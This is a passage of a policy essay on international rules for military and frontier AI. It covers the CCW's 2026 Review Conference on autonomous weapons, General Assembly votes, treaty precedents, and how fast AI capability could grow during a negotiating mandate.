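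Inspectors who find the chips still have to learn what the chips are being used for. A data centre that runs a model for customers can look much like one that is training a new model with reinforcement learning, because in both cases the model spends most of its time producing answers. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and that the developer keep a record of the training between snapshots. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training and check that it produced the next snapshot. They would need access to data and code that companies guard closely, perhaps in a secure facility that neither side controls alone. Türkiye's statement about source code suggests that some governments would resist giving this access, even for weapons they have agreed to discuss.

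Under licensing, a developer must get approval before training a system or before passing some later threshold. OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks works roughly like this. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying advanced systems that had not gone through a federal evaluation programme. Evaluators can get better evidence at deployment because they have a finished model to test, but by then the model exists and somebody could have stolen it.

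Opponents of licensing argue that large companies can afford the paperwork and small competitors cannot, so the rule would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. A high computing threshold answers much of this objection, since a firm that can pay for 100,000 chips can also pay for a compliance department. A harder objection to answer is that regulators don't yet know what evidence to require for a licence. They could end up approving every application, which would make the licence a formality, or rejecting them all, which would ban frontier models without a vote.

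### Models that armies use

Even a strict civilian law on development would leave out much of what governments do. The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's law has a similar exemption. The UN text covers the use of lethal autonomous weapons in armed conflict. A general model can move from one set of rules to the other, or fall outside both, without any change to its weights.

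Suppose a European developer sells the same model to an insurer and to an army. The AI Act places light duties on the insurer's claims system. If the army installs the model in a drone that finds and attacks its own targets, the UN text applies. If the army instead uses the model to suggest targets for an officer to approve, the UN rules for such a drone do not apply, because a person has determined each target. The AI Act doesn't cover that use either. The developer keeps its duties under the Act for general-purpose models as long as it also sells the model to civilians, but those duties do not govern how an officer relies on the model's suggestions.

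When the United States went to war with Iran, its forces picked out almost 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of a chatbot made by Anthropic, according to IANS's summary of the *Washington Post* story. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have worked at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. Still, at that pace, approval by a person may not be a sufficient safeguard. Humanitarian law applied to every strike, but there was no agreed international rule on how well the model had to perform before an army used it this way. States could take this up in the new UN forum on military uses of AI discussed in *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026).

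The gap is wider outside war. An intelligence agency might run an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks in peacetime, and that agent may be the most capable hacking system in the country. The UN text does not apply because the agent kills nobody and there is no armed conflict, and the AI Act's national security exemption excludes it.

An exemption like this could defeat the purpose of a capability limit. A government might forbid companies to train a model above some threshold and then train one in a defence laboratory, or pay a company to do it under a military contract. A rival government would have to assume this was happening. The chemical and biological conventions have no such exemption. Armies may keep small amounts of dangerous material to develop protection, but under the chemical convention they must declare their work with the most dangerous agents and admit inspectors.

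States accepted those terms for weapons that most generals had come to regard as unreliable and of limited use. By contrast, they expect AI to help with almost everything an army does. A development limit that covered defence laboratories would mean opening some of their most valuable programmes to inspection, while exempting those laboratories would give every government a legal way around the limit.

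## Choosing a forum and a decision rule

A government that worries about a rival's secret laboratories wants the rival to accept the same limit, and whether the rival does depends partly on where they negotiate. Governments have used two forums with different decision rules for autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly votes, so a large majority can pass a resolution over Russian or American objections, but the resolution isn't legally binding. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can adopt a binding protocol, but only if none of them objects.

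### Four years of votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice, once in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and again in plenary some weeks later. The totals can differ a lot because delegations miss one vote or the other. In 2023 the first LAWS resolution got 164 votes in committee and 152 in plenary, though few governments had changed their minds. So only votes at the same stage are worth comparing. The results below are from the First Committee.

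| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views and report on them | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | States should hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | The CCW's expert group should complete the set of elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | The CCW should move on to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 |

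The Assembly adopted the first three resolutions in plenary by votes of 152 to 4 (11 abstentions), 166 to 3 (15 abstentions), and 164 to 6 (7 abstentions).

The resolutions asked for more each year, from a report to negotiations, but support hardly changed. The 2024 resolution mentioned a two-tiered approach but asked states only to discuss the subject. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so a government could vote yes without wanting a binding rule or a ban.

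Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, but only 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, and they make up a majority of its members. But those states were endorsing the drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final week's deletions.

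Russia has voted against all four resolutions. The United States voted for the first two and, under President Trump, against the last two. India voted against the 2023 resolution, arguing that the Assembly would be duplicating the CCW's work, but has not voted against one since. China has never voted against one. It abstained in 2023 and again in October 2026, when the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

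Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as a more flexible venue than the CCW for applying moral and political pressure. The Assembly also includes the states that never joined the CCW. So far, though, it has used its votes mainly to urge the CCW to move faster.

### How one party can stop the CCW

Under consensus, a decision passes without a vote if no delegation objects, so a single objection blocks it. The chair proposes the decision, asks whether anyone objects, and brings down the gavel if nobody does. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay silent, or accept it and put its own interpretation on the record, as Türkiye did in September.

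A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government can use this power against a rule that would never apply to it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. Russia could therefore let other countries write a protocol on LAWS and not join it.

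It has reasons not to. If a hundred countries joined, some might stop buying or hosting weapons that broke the protocol, and Russia would have to justify its own weapons under a standard it had not helped write. The United States has made a more principled version of this argument. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States said in a working paper of 4 November that non-binding rules would avoid creating one legal regime for countries that ratified a treaty and another for those that did not.

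The convention's parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that their 2021 review conference ended without binding controls on autonomous weapons after eight years of discussion. According to Reaching Critical Will, delegations skipped the general debate at the 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

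The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide whether the work would continue and what it should produce. Three plans had been proposed beforehand. The last row of the table shows the decision.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
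| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Mandate as adopted | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries listed no prohibitions or restrictions in their proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they wanted negotiators to build on the September set of elements. This kept the group broad, because governments could sign up without first agreeing on what to ban. Schialer, who was due to chair the committee handling the question, kept the aim of a protocol and allowed an extra year.

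The American paper argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster and revise them more easily as technology and military practice changed. It also said that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions. The argument about speed is less convincing because the United States also asked for five years. Governments could use a voluntary code as soon as they agreed on it, since it needs no ratification, but under this plan that agreement would come later than the seven countries' draft treaty.

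The position of the larger European states is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, mentions support for a new protocol, or openness to one, among European and NATO states, China and Iran. But it lists Britain, France and Germany with the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both statements could be true if those three governments were willing to open talks on a protocol without promising to accept the result. That would put them between the seven countries, three of which are also European, and the United States.

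*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. The dispute was about observers. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting organisations such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the convention was working.

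A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, Løvold reports, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed sure what the term meant. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "framework", then "protocol", then the presumption that the instrument would become one. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

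Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Løvold, who favours a treaty, holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates looked for something everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, because a delegation can negotiate in good faith and still want a weak result.

### The mandate the parties adopted

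The parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to LAWS, which measures would help armies follow it, and whether states need to codify or develop the law. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It must recommend in its 2028 report what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

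A protocol could still result, but a state that doesn't want one now has two chances to stop it. It can block the recommendation in the expert group, which also works by consensus, or later block adoption by the parties.

日本時事新聞 observes that the decision takes its deadline from the plan for a protocol and its ten days of meetings a year from the United States' proposal, but adopts neither side's position on binding force. The decision goes a step beyond the 2023 mandate, under which the group was to prepare elements for an instrument, not the instrument itself. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity, while Switzerland's foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

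Supporters of a treaty could have vetoed the mandate too. Stop Killer Robots had said before the conference that states should reject anything aimed at less than a protocol. If supporters had followed this advice, the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons after 2026, and supporters would have had a strong reason to start again elsewhere. Instead, they accepted two more years of talks with an uncertain result. That was reasonable if they think a later American government might return to its 2024 position, but not if they expect the same veto in 2028.

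### What the two-tier structure contributed

The structure let governments with different aims work on the same text. Austria could treat the prohibitions as the beginning of a treaty, while the United States could read them as a summary of existing law and the conditions as good military practice. They could discuss how long a drone may stay active, for example, without first settling that disagreement. Dozens of states endorsed the text as a basis for negotiations, and in September even its critics did not block it.

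It is hard to know how much the tiers contributed to this, because the open wording of the 2023 mandate and three years of work on one draft also helped. A single list of principles might have done as well with the same chair and mandate, since states also agreed on the 2019 guiding principles, which had no prohibition tier.

The order of events in September suggests that cutting the text did more to secure consensus than the two-tier structure did. The July draft had the two tiers and wide support, but consensus came only after the final day's cuts, which left the tiers in place. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC told the Review Conference that the expert group had been unable to agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. The ICRC added that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but was left out of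 the text.

A two-tier text is easy to weaken. If a delegation objects to a prohibition, the chair can replace it with one that repeats existing law, and the text still appears to ban some weapons and regulate others. If a treaty consisted of a single ban, such as a ban on blinding lasers, everyone would notice its removal.

In November the parties went further and removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate. But Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told the news agency AFP that the next two years should settle "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The parties also endorsed the September elements. The two tiers are therefore still the likely outline of the next text, but no party has promised to adopt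 rules under either one.

### The argument for keeping everyone in the room

Supporters of consensus point out that a rule on autonomous weapons matters most for the armies that build them. Those armies' governments participate often in the CCW. Automated Decision Research counted interventions at the expert group's March 2026 session and found that Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. A delegation that expects a treaty to pass without its agreement has less reason to explain how its weapons work or to suggest wording it could accept.

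Japan made a similar case in 2024, telling the UN that rules would be effective only if they were made by consensus with the technologically advanced states taking part. Japan's neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea, so a protocol that Japan joined without them would restrict its own forces but not the weapons that worry it.

The best evidence for deciding by consensus is the protocol on blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties adopted without a vote and which the United States, Russia and China all joined. But armies never had much use for those lasers, whereas several think they need autonomous drones, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

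### What happened when states left

The landmine talks, by contrast, moved outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their restrictions on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited any government that wanted a full ban to return and sign one within fourteen months. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection would have blocked the treaty.

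The states that joined have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also had some effect on countries that stayed out, since the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards. But Russia, China and India never joined, and Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Several countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty, according to Swissinfo. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which borders each of them. A ban without the main powers can last for a quarter of a century and then lose the members that feel most threatened by a neighbour outside it.

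The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in much the same way. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway offered to host separate talks. These began in February 2007 and ended with a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, the time this one took.

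The drafters of the Convention on Cluster Munitions also had to decide what counted as a cluster munition. They left out certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which has to detect and attack a single target and switch itself off if it fails. Governments that wanted a strong ban still made a technical exception, without giving any government a veto.

The United States then asked the CCW to adopt a weaker protocol, which would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 about fifty states refused, mostly because they thought it would legitimise newer ones. So consensus can also stop a weaker rule from competing with a stronger one. But the refusal left Russia, China and the United States, which own most of the world's cluster munitions, without any new limit.

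Governments' third option is to take a text to the General Assembly after one or more states have blocked consensus on it. In March 2013 Iran, Syria and North Korea stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia and China abstained, though China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted in favour but never ratified it. This route keeps the jointly negotiated text and removes the veto at the last step. It could suit LAWS if the expert group produces a good draft in 2028 and one or two states reject it, but it would be less useful if those states weaken the draft first.

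After the failed conference of 2021, Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners already thought a separate process might be necessary. Five years later they had a text backed by 76 states, and nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of binding negotiations, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler. That is enough support for a treaty, but it is less certain than it was for mines that a treaty would change how armies fight. Governments outside the treaty would find it easier to deny that they were ignoring it, because the wreck of a drone rarely shows whether a person approved its target, whereas a photograph can show that an army laid a mine.

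### Forums for a limit on AI

How much an AI agreement loses when major powers stay out depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. When a country gives up landmines, its own farmers are safer even if other countries keep their mines. A national duty on the insurer's claims agents likewise protects that country's customers whatever other countries do. But if one superintelligent system could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, a ban that covered 160 countries and missed the one that builds the system would achieve very little. An engineered pandemic would also cross borders.

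The two tiers might therefore belong in different forums. Countries can adopt most of the conditions for permitted agents separately and compare results later. But a ban on a catastrophic capability is worth little until the few countries that could build it accept the ban.

**The United Nations.** In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research without prescribing policy, and governments use the dialogue to exchange views, but neither can adopt a rule. Both deal only with non-military AI. Military uses are discussed separately at the UN, as Vestner and Cleobury describe, so the same AI model could come up in two forums with different delegates and no common text.

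The panel could still be useful, because a common assessment would give governments something to base a threshold on. Delegates in Geneva share a rough idea of what a drone can do, but governments disagree about what AI agents can do now, let alone in two years. American support is doubtful, since the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

In September 2026, a group of 21 countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The United States and China were not among them. If these countries wrote a treaty the way Canada and Norway did, it could set duties for AI companies that sell in their markets, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from training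 a model at home.

The nearest precedent for a treaty among a few leading states is probably the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing nuclear tests since 1958 but could not agree on inspections for underground ones. In 1963 they agreed within two weeks to leave out underground tests and ban those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. Other countries joined later, but France and China did not. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

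The United States and China could make a similar agreement on AI by starting with what each can check without entering the other's laboratories, such as very large training runs. They already talk about related subjects. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials said during the week of the Review Conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

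A small group can move quickly because few members can veto a decision, but each veto is more serious. If either country left, the other would have little reason to stay. The group might also write rules that suit its own companies and press other countries to accept them. It would have to add members as more countries became able to train dangerous models, which happens sooner when training becomes cheaper or somebody publishes a model's weights.

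**National and regional law** is where the binding rules are at present. A legislature can pass a law by majority, so one opponent cannot stop it. The European Union's governments decided on the AI Act by qualified majority, which takes 55% of the member states representing 65% of the population. The amendment that added two bans became law less than eight months after the European Commission proposed the wider package. By comparison, the CCW's expert group will have held one five-day session in its first eight months.

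A country's law applies only to companies that operate or sell there. A company can keep a product off the European market, and a government can relax its rules to attract the company. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention shows how national law and a treaty might be combined. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but doesn't name any such uses. That wording made it easier for governments with different views to sign, but it also allows one party to ban a system that another promotes while both comply.

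### How far AI could move during one mandate

The CCW's new mandate lasts about 24 months. AI may change a great deal in that time, and METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

2^(m/d).

METR's original estimate, published in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The table applies both rates to three of the Geneva timetables, as if governments had been negotiating about AI agents.

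| Timetable | Months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries' proposal | 12 | 3 times | 7 times |
| Adopted mandate | 24 | 11 times | 48 times |
| US proposal | 60 | 380 times | about 16,000 times |

Suppose that, when the talks begin, the best agents have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 hours, or two working days. After 24 months at the slower rate, they could do tasks that take an expert about 176 hours, or roughly a month of work. At the faster rate, they could do tasks that take 768 hours, or about 19 weeks of work. Delegates who agreed in the first session to regulate agents that work unattended for a day would, by the last session, be voting on agents that could do much longer tasks.

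These are extrapolations, and the figure for five years is too large to take literally. The trend could slow, for example if computing power becomes scarce, or it could speed up. A doubling every three months would give a factor of 256 over the mandate. An agent that can complete longer tasks also isn't necessarily more dangerous. It may become able to write a large program without getting any better at making a virus.

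The delay continues after adoption. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and the most recent one entered into force three years after it was adopted. An AI agreement that took two years to negotiate and three to enter into force would have been in preparation for five years, as long as the American plan for weapons.

The functional definition of LAWS can remain useful despite this sort of delay. But a limit set at 10^26 operations, or at a time horizon of 24 hours, could be useless by the time it takes effect, either because ordinary products have passed it or because smaller models have become dangerous.

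The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a decision rule for this problem. Countries choose whether to join, but a two-thirds vote of the parties, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, can tighten the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. In practice the parties have reached consensus, but a government that objects knows that the others could outvote it.

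An AI treaty could work the same way. The leading states would have to agree unanimously on which kinds of capability to limit, because none can be forced to join. They could then let a qualified majority, advised by a scientific panel, adjust the thresholds and tests each year. The United States and China would probably insist that the majority include both of them, which would leave only those two governments with a veto. They might also refuse to let anyone else set a limit on their own laboratories. In that case, they could agree that each threshold expires after a year unless they renew it, so a government that wanted to keep an outdated limit would have to argue for it again.
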